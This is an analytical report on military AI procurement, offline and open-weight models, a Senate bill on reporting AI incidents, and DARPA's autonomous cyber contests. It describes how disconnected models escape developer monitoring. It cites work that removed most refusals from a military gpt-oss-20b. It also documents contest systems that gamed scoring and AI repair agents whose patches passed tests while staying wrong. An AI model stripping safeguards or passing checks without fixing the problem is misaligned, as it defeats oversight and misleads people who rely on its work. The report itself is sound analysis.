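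It is unclear whether the Pentagon influenced the March draft. The wording suggests a connection, as does the timing, two months after Hegseth issued his memo and just after the dispute with Anthropic became public. But GSA and the Pentagon answer to the same president, and GSA officials might have proposed the licence anyway. The final version of the clause tells vendors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" their models for accuracy and objectivity. Hegseth's memo also makes objectivity a main criterion for buying models, but both requirements follow a White House order of July 2025 on ideological bias in AI, so the civilian one probably didn't come from the Pentagon.

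The draft would also have made some kinds of spillover harder. It prohibited vendors from using government data to train or improve models for other customers, and reserved custom work for the government's exclusive use. A company that tuned an agent for a tax office couldn't have sold the result to a bank without permission. Pullin and colleagues report that the June version kept the ban on training and still gave the government ownership of custom work. Under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, by contrast, military work is expected to inform what developers release.

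The draft also required vendors to give agencies a way to supervise the system and intervene, and required AI agents to summarise their intermediate steps and decision points. The June version kept similar requirements. An agency could therefore have removed a developer's limits on use while becoming better able to check what an AI agent had done. However, a requirement to record steps doesn't require anyone to approve them.

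### Commercial customers

A bank or hospital that uses Claude or ChatGPT has its own contract and must follow the developer's ordinary usage policy. The Pentagon's terms, the court rulings and the GSA clause don't change those obligations. The best-documented change to a policy covering all customers came in January 2024, when OpenAI removed its ban on military use. Hegseth's memo came two years later, so it can't have caused the change, though the prospect of military contracts might have.

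Developers may still have loosened their commercial policies after January 2026 for related reasons. Comparing dated versions of each policy would reveal any changes, and a developer's explanation might show whether the Pentagon influenced those changes. Most businesses have little use for permission to build autonomous weapons or watch a whole population, so they have no obvious reason to ask for the military's terms. Police forces might ask for them, particularly for surveillance, so "any lawful use" would be more likely to appear next in police contracts than in commercial ones.

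Civilian agencies have also continued to buy from Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded. On 27 October GSA announced a new agreement that gives federal agencies 40 percent off the usage price of Claude, with no minimum purchase. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appear solid. Lin's rulings against Trump's ban had removed a major obstacle to such a deal, so the agreement doesn't show that civilian agencies would have resisted the ban. The agreement also replaces the old price of a dollar per user with payment based on usage, a term taken from the private sector, where it is increasingly common.

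### The October Senate bill

Congress has considered using the Pentagon's buying power to make developers more careful. In October 2026, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

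Those companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their models' weights. They would also report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions nobody had asked for. They would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report worrying behaviour after finding it material. They would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

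Because military and civilian products often share a model, these rules could affect both. A developer that has to report unprompted actions needs a way to detect them, and it might use the same monitoring for its civilian agents. The rules would then have made civilian AI development more cautious, unless the developer would have built the monitoring anyway.

The $100 million threshold could leave out some of the developers the senators presumably have in mind. The 2025 awards were worth up to $200 million each, but public records list OpenAI's and Anthropic's at about $2 million. Such awards would meet the threshold only if officials used the ceiling rather than the amount committed.

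The duties Vincent describes concern security and reporting. The Pentagon would learn more about how models behave, but developers wouldn't regain the right to restrict what the military does with them. The bill will also lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

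## Models that run without a link to their developer

The Senate bill would require developers to report what their models do, which is possible only if they can observe it. They usually can when a model runs in the cloud, because every request passes through servers that the developer or a partner operates. When a model runs on a disconnected laptop, the developer may never learn that anyone has used it.

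### What the developer loses

Suppose a staff officer asks a model to rank thirty buildings by their value to the enemy. The request goes through roughly the same steps with or without a link to the developer, but the developer has much less control without one.

| Step | Cloud service | Disconnected laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The officer signs in | The developer can suspend the account | Anyone who can unlock the laptop can use the model |
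| A filter scans the request | The developer can change the filter within hours | Only filters installed beforehand run, and the owner may be able to remove them |
| The model answers or refuses | The newest version responds | The version from the day of installation responds |
| The system records the exchange | The developer can look for suspicious patterns, if the contract allows it | Any record stays on the laptop |
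| Somebody finds a flaw | The developer fixes it for every user at once | The flaw remains until somebody brings an update |

The model's trained refusals still work offline because they are part of its weights. But if someone finds a way around them, a developer may be able to block it in a cloud model within a day, while a laptop that has just left on a six-week patrol will have the flaw until it returns. The developer also cannot notice patterns across requests, such as questions about every building in a city in one night, which might look suspicious even though each question looks ordinary by itself.

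Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to keep strengthening its security and monitoring as it learned from real use. It can't do that with a model that sends no data back.

The Pentagon may see some of these losses as advantages. No company can remotely disable a disconnected copy, which suits the White House's June memorandum. But disconnection conflicts with the Department of War strategy's call for "rapid model updates across all echelons", because a unit without a link has to wait for updates.

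A model can run in the cloud without its developer having access to it. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, which has no connection to outside networks. *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Google was also negotiating to install more processors for its Gemini model inside classified sites. A model at such a site runs in a data center, but its developer may have no more contact with it than with a model on a laptop. *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026) reports that Google has accepted little control over how the military deploys Gemini there, whereas OpenAI says it runs and updates its own filters on the Pentagon's classified cloud.

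### The cloud-only argument

OpenAI says its agreement can't lead to fully autonomous weapons, because powering them "would require edge deployment" and the agreement covers only the cloud. The reasoning seems to be that a weapon that must keep working after losing its radio link needs its model on board, so a model that runs only in the cloud couldn't power it. The company also says that running the models in the cloud lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

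According to *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026), OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan has argued that technical controls like these are often more reliable than contract clauses. Mulligan also said the Pentagon had not asked OpenAI to change how its models behave. That is hard to reconcile with the clause on "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed.

The argument holds for a drone that picks its own target after jamming has cut it off, but it is weaker for a drone that still has a link. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reports that during Anthropic's negotiations, someone suggested a similar compromise under which the Pentagon would promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of weapons. Anthropic wasn't satisfied, reasoning that cloud and edge now form a gradient because battlefield networks can connect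 drones to distant data centers. Even if drones can operate alone, a military will want to keep them connected to its most powerful models for as long as possible.

A cloud model could also finish its part before the link goes down. Suppose a model in a data center picks forty targets from the night's imagery, and an hour later forty drones carry the coordinates into a jammed area. No drone has a language model on board. If software loaded the list straight onto the drones, the cloud model's selection determined what they would attack. If an officer had chosen from the list first, the request and answer passing through OpenAI's filters might be the same, so the filters couldn't detect from the text whether anyone had reviewed it. OpenAI engineers with security clearance might know if they were working with the military unit involved.

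Glover reports that an unnamed source told The Verge that identification, tracking and analysis before a strike mostly run on large algorithms in the cloud. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Michael Horowitz, presents generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones. Keeping a model off the drone does not reduce that danger, because a cloud model's advice would appear on the dashboard.

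Cloud-only deployment therefore makes oversight possible, but does not in itself keep a model out of weapons. OpenAI can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers only because it keeps access to the model, though it may not use these powers.

### Open-weight models

Some OpenAI models can also run without a link to the company. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run or retrain it. The model has about 20 billion weights, or parameters. OpenAI stored most of them in about four bits each, so the model takes up little more than 10 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop.

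Two months later, EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds offline assistants for soldiers, had a military version. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes further training on 1.6 million questions and answers, which other AI models had generated from military documents and websites. The paper compares the resulting model with GPT-5, then one of the best cloud models, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The military version did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference.

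Some of those ties are weak evidence that the models perform equally well. On the cyber questions at medium effort, the offline model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, but with only 142 questions that difference could be chance. GPT-5 was clearly better on the questions for combat medics at high effort, where the offline model made about 69 percent more errors. The company also wrote or commissioned the tests, keeps them secret and used another AI model to grade the answers. Still, a medic who has lost the link can't use GPT-5, so a somewhat worse model may be the best one available.

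OpenAI's agreement keeps its closed models off military devices, but EdgeRunner 20B shows the limits of the cloud-only argument. It is a retrained OpenAI model that soldiers can carry on a laptop, and OpenAI can't monitor it or take it back. Small vision models suit weapons better than language models do, which probably does more than any deployment rule to keep language models out of drones. The cloud-only rule matters more for planning, where OpenAI can at least withhold its strongest models from users it can't monitor.

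### Why armed forces want offline models

FitzGerald and colleagues explain that armed forces cannot always rely on cloud services, because an enemy may destroy the data center or the network, and because security rules keep classified work off public networks even in peacetime. In early 2026, drones struck three data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. NatSecPulse's *Defense Tech Signal Wednesday* (2026) calls these the first confirmed combat hits on large American-run data centers.

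A unit may also have to keep its radios silent so the enemy can't locate it. A presentation at MHSRS, the US military's medical research symposium, sets out a requirement for a battlefield medicine chatbot that a soldier can carry and use without a wireless connection. According to the presentation, developers should minimise invented answers, but stakeholders want a "90% solution".

The January 2026 strategy promises to invest in computing power "from datacenters to the edge", and vendors now cover most of that range. At the large end, Google's Palmer (2025) announced in May 2025 that the company's air-gapped cloud and a portable version of it could hold data classified as secret. According to Google's Kobuke, the US Air Force used the portable version, a rugged box, that year in an exercise where links were poor or missing. At the small end, Legion Intelligence showed special forces a laptop-class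 system and packages of AI agents for particular roles in May 2026 (Military Embedded Systems, *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system*, 2026). In August 2026, EdgeRunner and the US Army's AI center announced an open-weight model that they had tuned on Army data for air-gapped use, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*.

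Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026) reports that an American special operations command in the Pacific and AWS plan small computing clusters that each serve a battalion of a few thousand troops, instead of larger ones for divisions of 20,000 or more. They first assumed that units would stay connected until fighting began and that most of the AI would run in the cloud. While designing the clusters, they found that smaller models could do more of the work locally than they had expected. Commanders would specify which of a unit's tasks people do and which agents do, so the clusters are meant to run agents as well as answer questions.

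Tucker (2026) reports in *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* that the Marines plan to evaluate software that connects nearby devices over whatever links they have when the cloud is unavailable.

### Why civilians want them

Civilians have had their own reasons for wanting models on local hardware. A phone that processes a message itself responds faster and doesn't send the message to anyone. In June 2025 Apple let other companies' apps use the language model on its devices, which has about 3 billion parameters and works offline. In the same month Google DeepMind announced a version of its robotics model that runs on the robot. A car that loses its connection in a tunnel has much the same problem as a drone in a jammed area, except that the drone faces an opponent who may try to extend the jamming.

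Factories and regulated businesses care more about controlling their data. Samsung SDS, a Korean technology company, runs Gemini on its own premises to predict when machines will fail and to check quality. Its chief executive says this avoids delays and protects the company's intellectual property (Sambi, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, 2026). In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on a single air-gapped server with eight Nvidia processors (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* lists banks, hospitals and universities, as well as defence, among the intended customers.

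Armies and civilian companies such as insurers also have a financial reason to run models on their own machines. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that giving a cloud agent 25 tasks every working day would cost about $6,300 a year per employee at 2025 prices. A model on a machine the employer already owns has no charge per use.

Some civilian projects closely resemble military ones. *Survival LLM*, a free assistant for blackouts and first aid, meets nearly the same need as the Army's battlefield medicine chatbot but has no military customer. It picks a model to fit the user's computer. Its maker ran a very small test of 22 emergency questions. A model with 27 billion parameters got 21 right on a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory, and one with 8 billion, for computers with as little as 16 gigabytes, got 14 right.

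### Where disconnection spreads from

Most of the technology seems to have passed from commerce to defence. EdgeRunner started from a model OpenAI had released publicly. FitzGerald and colleagues measured the original model at 262 tokens a second on an Nvidia gaming card, 95 on a MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. Intel's *EdgeRunner ODIN* says EdgeRunner's assistant runs entirely on "AI PCs", ordinary computers with chips for AI. The military contribution has been mainly training data, rugged equipment and approval for secret networks.

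Google's air-gapped cloud is the best candidate for spillover from military to civilian AI. When Google brought its latest Gemini Flash models to customers with the connected version in April 2026, air-gapped customers already had access. If military orders paid for fitting Gemini onto sealed hardware, they may have brought a local Gemini to factories sooner. But Google markets the sealed version to any government or business with strict rules on data, and TechRadar's *Google Cloud unveils its most rugged and tough deployment to date* mentions disaster zones and remote research stations as uses for the portable box. Those customers might have been enough to justify the work without military orders, and Google's early orders would show who paid for it.

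Military demand is more likely to affect models that must work for weeks without outside contact than lightweight models in general. Defense One suggests that the Pacific project might reshape how developers build lightweight models, which is possible because AWS also sells to civilians, but phone makers need small models for far more devices than the Pentagon will ever buy. A bank that keeps its data in-house can still let updates in, and a phone usually reconnects within hours. Few civilians outside shipping, mining and disaster relief need a model to work without contact for longer than that.

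### Safeguards that work offline

Commercial vendors are developing some protections that don't need a link. The air-gapped Gemini server uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the processor works on it, and the model disappears when someone unplugs the machine. Google's on-premises software can also log every call to a model. These measures help protect the model from theft and help the customer audit its own staff. But they don't let Google see how the customer uses the model, and a customer that approves of a harmful use has no reason to report it.

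Published military work on refusals has aimed to remove them. *EdgeRunner 20B* promises models that are reliable while respecting the laws of armed conflict, but doesn't say how those laws would be enforced on a laptop. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports high refusal rates on soldiers' legitimate questions, and describes removing most refusals from a military version of gpt-oss-20b with little loss of accuracy on other military tasks. The owner of an open-weight model can therefore remove most of its refusals.

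The developer of a closed model could regain some control by making the model expire. For example, a server might need a new key every 30 days, so that a stolen or misused server would eventually stop working. This could be acceptable to a hospital but probably not to an army, because the key might expire during a siege. The White House memorandum also tells agencies not to let a supplier have that kind of control.

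## DARPA's two contests for autonomous cyber systems

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, were contests for software that had to work without a user. Even a model on a disconnected laptop has a user who can read its answer before acting on it. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, which finds security flaws in other software, proves that they are real and repairs them without human help. The rules barred human involvement, as they did in DARPA's races for driverless vehicles, so the contests are a clear case of a military autonomy requirement. They also produced detailed records of what went wrong when nobody was there to help.

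### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA wanted machines to find and repair software flaws within seconds, without people slowing the process. According to its *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), analysts estimated that people took ten months on average to find and repair flaws like those in the contest. Over 100 American teams and organisations registered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

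Before play began, DARPA put an air gap around the machines "to enforce the autonomy policy", according to its *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016). Staff had to remove every wireless device and disconnect every cable that crossed the boundary. No digital media could go in, and a robot carried data out. DARPA's *Finalist Event Information* made attendance optional for the teams. Referees could enter, pause the game and replace faulty contest equipment, but nobody could help a system decide what to do.

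Each system defended its own copies of a set of programs that it had never seen before, and attacked its rivals' copies. Play lasted for over 95 rounds of about four and a half minutes each. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. For each program in each round, a system's score was

availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a repaired program lost functions, or if it ran more than 5 percent slower or used more than 5 percent more memory than the original.
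- Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program during that round, and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system itself broke into.

A system could therefore score at most 4. Because the terms were multiplied, a program that achieved perfect security by doing nothing scored zero.

Installing a repair took a program out of service for one round, in which it earned no points. Suppose a rival breaks into a program every round, so its owner, which isn't attacking anyone, earns 1 point a round. With a good repair, the owner earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each later round, so it breaks even after two rounds and gains from the third. If nobody is attacking the program, the owner already earns 2 points a round and never recovers the points it loses during the repair. Competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so the best strategy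 was usually to wait for an attack before repairing. Several systems repaired early anyway and lost points.

Other mistakes would have been obvious to anyone watching. One system installed repairs that reduced its availability to zero and left them in place, because its team had at the last minute removed the code for responding to poor availability. Another withdrew repairs that worked perfectly, because an unrelated program on the same computer was using up processor time. A third replaced successful attacks with random guesses.

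The scoring was automatic too. Price and colleagues ruled out "expert judgment" of any kind because there were too many submissions for people to mark. Teams found ways around the measurements. The organisers had added an unneeded document and a pointless calculation to their small programs so that a small repair wouldn't look like a large slowdown. Some teams deleted this padding and used the resources this freed for general defences that masked flaws without correcting them, an approach the organisers had hoped to discourage.

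### Mayhem

The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem looked for flaws mainly through fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It is fast but bad at guessing exact values. If a program continues only when a four-byte field holds one particular number, a random guess will succeed about once in 4.3 billion tries. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, follows the program's branches and solves for a value that satisfies each condition. It can easily find the four-byte number, but it is slow, and most programs have too many paths for it to follow them all.

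Mayhem passed work between fuzzing and symbolic execution. Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that 67 percent of the bugs Mayhem found came from fuzzing and 33 percent from symbolic execution. These figures understate symbolic execution's contribution, because it often reached a promising part of a program and then handed over to the fuzzer, which found the bug.

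For defence, Mayhem prepared several versions of each program. Some had general protections, and others had an extra safety check at the site of a particular bug. Mayhem generated tests from the original program and ran them on every version to check whether it still worked and how much slower it was. Then it chose which version to deploy, if any. If a repair slowed the program by more than 5 percent, Mayhem might keep running the flawed original unless it detected a likely attack on the program. A company's security manager makes the same kind of choice when a patch threatens to disrupt the business, but usually has longer to decide than Mayhem's four and a half minutes.

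Mayhem won $2 million and an invitation to the contest for human hackers that followed at the DEF CON convention. It finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555. However, it was only 1,321 points behind the next team and was beating some teams on two of the three days. Its performance in 2016 fell short of the reasoning abilities "exceeding those of human experts" that DARPA had asked for.

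Brumley co-founded ForAllSecure and was also faculty mentor to the human team that won, so he could compare the two. His human team once suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem exploited it in a fraction of a second. But people were better at deciding where to look and could invent new kinds of attack. Brumley concluded that a person's intuition about where to look could direct the machine's brute force, which is an argument for using people and machines together, something DARPA's rules had prevented.

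### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran its second contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research, and aimed it at civilian use from the start. This time the organisers used real software, planting flaws in open-source projects that hospitals, companies and public utilities depend on. The tasks copied ordinary software development work, such as checking a whole project before a release or a newly proposed change. All the finalists had to publish their systems for anyone to use.

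Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. DARPA cut off the teams' access to their own systems when the round opened. The systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), whose study, *SoK*, is based on the contest's records and the systems' code. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models.

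The systems were less isolated than in 2016, because they could call approved language models over the internet. They needed the frontier developers' cloud services, so the contest tested whether they could operate without people but not whether they could operate offline. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in model credits for development. Microsoft supplied expert advice and computing credits for the semifinal. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *ATLANTIS* that the organisers negotiated usage limits for Anthropic's models more than four times as high as the standard ones.

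DARPA also hoped to influence foundation models. Its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists fostering their "growth and adaptation" for security work as an objective. The contest gave teams little reason to pursue this, because training their own models was expensive and uncertain. They mostly bought access to finished commercial models, and about 94 percent of their spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers may have learned something from the contest, but they supplied models they were already selling.

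### Points for speed and accuracy

A system could submit four kinds of work:

| Submission | Most points |
|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw: an input that makes the program fail | 2 |
| Repair | 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 1 |
| Report linking the items above for one flaw | 7, or a loss of up to 7 if a link is wrong |

The first three lost value over time. DARPA multiplied the points by 0.5 + t/(2T), where T is the time allowed for the challenge and t is the time remaining (for verdicts, the clock started when the warning arrived). In a 12-hour challenge, a correct repair was worth 6 × (0.5 + 9/24), or 5.25 points, after three hours and 3 points at the deadline. Each hour of delay reduced the score by only a quarter of a point, so an hour of further checks could be worthwhile if they were likely to catch a mistake.

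An accuracy multiplier then reduced the total for each challenge. If r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate, the multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)⁴:

| Accurate submissions | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 6.25% |
| 20% | 0.5904 | 41% |

This formula left teams room to experiment, but it penalized errors far less than a real user would. A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 percent of its points, even though installing its repairs in a hospital might destroy patient records. Linking a wrong repair to a flaw in a report carried a larger penalty, which gave teams some reason for caution.

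Software checked each repair by building the program, running its functional tests and trying every team's proofs of the same flaw. People reviewed the results after the round and could reject repairs that passed the tests in an absurd way, such as fixing an error in how a program frees memory by never freeing any. DARPA kept people out of the play in both 2016 and 2025, but kept them out of the scoring only in 2016.

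### Three ways to build a system

The top three teams differed in how much work they gave to language models. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, built Atlantis on the principle that several independent methods are more robust than one. It ran many bug finders that shared promising inputs, and eight repair agents of different designs. It also used a small open model that the team had trained to fetch relevant code. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) says that, to the company's knowledge, no other team used custom models in this way.

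Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with Buttercup. Its engineers split the work into fixed steps and used language models only where traditional tools worked poorly. They avoided the most powerful reasoning models because they believed mid-tier ones were good enough for well-defined tasks. Four agents handled each repair in sequence, from diagnosing the cause to reviewing failed attempts.

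RoboDuck, from the American and Korean company Theori, gave language models the most freedom. Its agents looked for suspicious code, tried to prove that each suspected flaw was real, and wrote repairs. They could submit a repair for an unproven flaw after waiting at least 45 minutes.

| | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Accuracy of repairs | 83.8% | 79.2% | 31.7% |
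| Spending on computing and models | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Points per $1,000 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

RoboDuck would have come second without the accuracy multiplier, which lowered its score by 16.3 points. Most of its bad submissions came in bursts on a few challenges, so the cause was probably a poor rule about when to submit rather than generally weak repairs. A person watching could have stopped a burst after the first few submissions.

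### Results

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so some early accounts give lower success rates. A user who ran only one of the systems would catch fewer flaws.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* describes this as the cost of each successful proof, repair, verdict or report, and gives total spending of $359,000. That total would cover about 2,360 successes at $152 each. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. One system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. If DARPA's average includes such duplicates, as seems likely, a useful result cost several times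 more than $152, though that could still be less than paying an expert.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. On 8 August 2025, DARPA counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and said that teams had supplied repairs for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them repaired. The counts probably differ because of timing. DARPA announced its figure at the awards, while it was still reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. Zhang and colleagues used the full contest database and had more time to work out which crashes had separate causes. By either count, every system found at least one real flaw.

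### What decided the ranking

Atlantis scored nearly 80 percent more than Buttercup, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to differences in stability. Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the contest. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth phases, most likely because a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse, which finished last, ran out of memory on its main computer and never recovered. Another system lost most of its points for repairs because of a fault in how it submitted its work. Even Atlantis failed on every challenge from one Java project without raising any alarm.

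To estimate how hard the challenges were, the researchers tried standard techniques on each planted flaw under laboratory conditions. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. They concluded that a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Several of the researchers, including the lead researcher, belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta. But the finding is unlikely to be self-serving, because it makes their victory seem less due to better AI.

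An operator could probably have cleared a full disk or restarted a crashed computer within the hour, but people were barred from intervening for almost six days, and these faults ended some teams' contests. The ranking is therefore a good guide to how the systems would perform unattended, but not to how they would compare if an engineer checked on them each morning.

### Repairs that pass the tests but are wrong

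An operator keeps a system running, while a reviewer decides whether its work is right. Zhang and colleagues' evidence on reviewing comes from an experiment with two general repair agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent taken from Atlantis. For each of the 63 planted flaws, the researchers gave both agents an input that triggered it. Two experts then read the repairs that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the program's tests.

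| | Passed every automatic test | Wrong on expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) |

The more accurate contest systems did better, with error rates of 16 percent for Atlantis (about six wrong repairs out of 37) and 21 percent for Buttercup (about five out of 24). These samples are small, and the comparison may also favour the contest systems, because they mostly repaired flaws they had found themselves, while the general agents had to attempt all 63. Extra checks probably helped too, such as testing a repair against several different proofs of the same flaw. Shellphish's system attacked each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the repair. All 11 of its counted repairs were right, though this may be partly because it submitted so few.

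Many of the wrong repairs removed the symptom but not the cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions. Other repairs broke something that the tests didn't cover. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another repair fixed a crash but introduced a memory leak.

Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of commercial agents and models, in their February 2026 versions, on the same 63 flaws. Researchers checked all 630 resulting patches by hand and found that between about 20 and 40 percent of those that passed every automatic check were still wrong. The best combination repaired about 45 flaws correctly, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. Models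 released since then may do better.

With default settings and no special engineering, the best commercial agents of early 2026 therefore had roughly the same error rate as the best contest systems. This is what we would expect if commerce leads. The contest teams reached that error rate first, but by less than a year.

### Doing without the reviewer

If a software project received 50 automatic repairs a month that passed every test, 10 to 20 of them would be wrong at the February 2026 rates. Without a reviewer, the project would install them all and mark the flaws as closed. An incomplete repair can then be worse than none, because nobody would have a reason to look at the flaw again.

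DARPA's case for speed doesn't require taking this risk with most flaws. In the second contest, systems submitted repairs after 45 minutes on average. If a person then took a day to review each repair, each flaw would be fixed in about a day, compared with the ten months DARPA cited in 2016. Nearly all the time saved comes from automating the search and the first draft of the repair.

Pressure to drop the human reviewer is more likely to come from cost. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code used about $120 of model time, and checking its repairs took a person-week. Team Atlanta tried a cheaper aid, in which several agents repaired the same flaw and another AI model chose among the results. Choosing among three candidates worked best on average, and the chosen repairs were usually better than any single agent's. But the model could still choose a wrong repair, and it couldn't help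 when all the candidates were wrong.

The argument for installing a repair before a person checks it is stronger during an attack. Rounds in the 2016 contest lasted less than five minutes, so a person who spent a day checking a repair would have missed the whole contest. A company under attack could install the repair at once and have someone review it the next morning, since a bad repair is usually easier to undo than a break-in.

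## What became of the contest systems in commercial security

When Mayhem won DARPA's first contest in 2016, it could find a flaw, write a repair, test it and install it without human involvement. For the next nine years, ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem, mainly sold its ability to find flaws.

### Mayhem as a product

ForAllSecure's co-founder, David Brumley, used the $2 million prize to start turning the contest entry, Mayhem, into a product. He told Brett, in *From Research to Reality*, that early interest from the Pentagon and from abroad was mostly in offensive tools, which the company didn't want to sell. China and Israel offered contracts, according to Simonite, in *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon*, but ForAllSecure signed with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In a trial on the control software of a passenger plane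 that also has a military version, Mayhem found a flaw within minutes, which the manufacturer confirmed and fixed.

In April 2020, after more than three years of prototyping, the unit awarded a five-year contract worth up to $45 million. Eversden (2020) lists Air Force, Navy and Army organisations among the users. The maximum was more than the company reportedly raised before its sale, which was at least $36 million, but the Pentagon may have spent much less than that maximum, as it seems to have done with the frontier developers.

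The military bought Mayhem before any company did. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* explains that new technology is expensive at first, so the company looked for buyers whose missions could fail because of a single flaw. Early chipmakers had relied on the same kind of buyer. ForAllSecure also built Mayhem to run both on closed military networks and in commercial clouds, which took perhaps 20 percent longer.

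Military users also helped narrow the product. ForAllSecure says it learned from its early users to concentrate on finding flaws. It still hoped to sell automatic repair, but its market research had found that lawyers thought a customer who let Mayhem alter a supplier's program might break the licence or lose the right to support. That objection is much weaker when a company repairs its own code, so it can't fully explain why repair came second.

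The Pentagon wanted fewer people involved in the search for software flaws. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)* says Mayhem removes the need for "a fully staffed team of cybersecurity analysts", who were scarce. It describes software that finds flaws and writes tests but, despite the word "remediation" in its title, does not mention installing repairs without human supervision.

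ForAllSecure launched its first commercial product in 2019. An engineer at Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, gave Mayhem sample photos, and it altered them until they crashed the company's image-resizing software. Cloudflare then made Mayhem a standard tool. The engineer told Simonite that this technique, called fuzzing, was still uncommon in industry because most tools needed careful adaptation to each program. Mayhem needed less. But Google already had a fuzzing tool that it said had found more than 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser, so large companies were automating the search for bugs without DARPA's help.

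### The sale to Bugcrowd

On 4 November 2025 Bugcrowd, which organises freelance hackers to test companies' software, announced that it had bought the business, by then renamed Mayhem Security. All 11 employees moved to Bugcrowd, and neither side disclosed the price, according to CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing*. The five-year Pentagon contract had expired that April. The announcement doesn't mention a successor contract, though it lists defence first among the industries Mayhem served.

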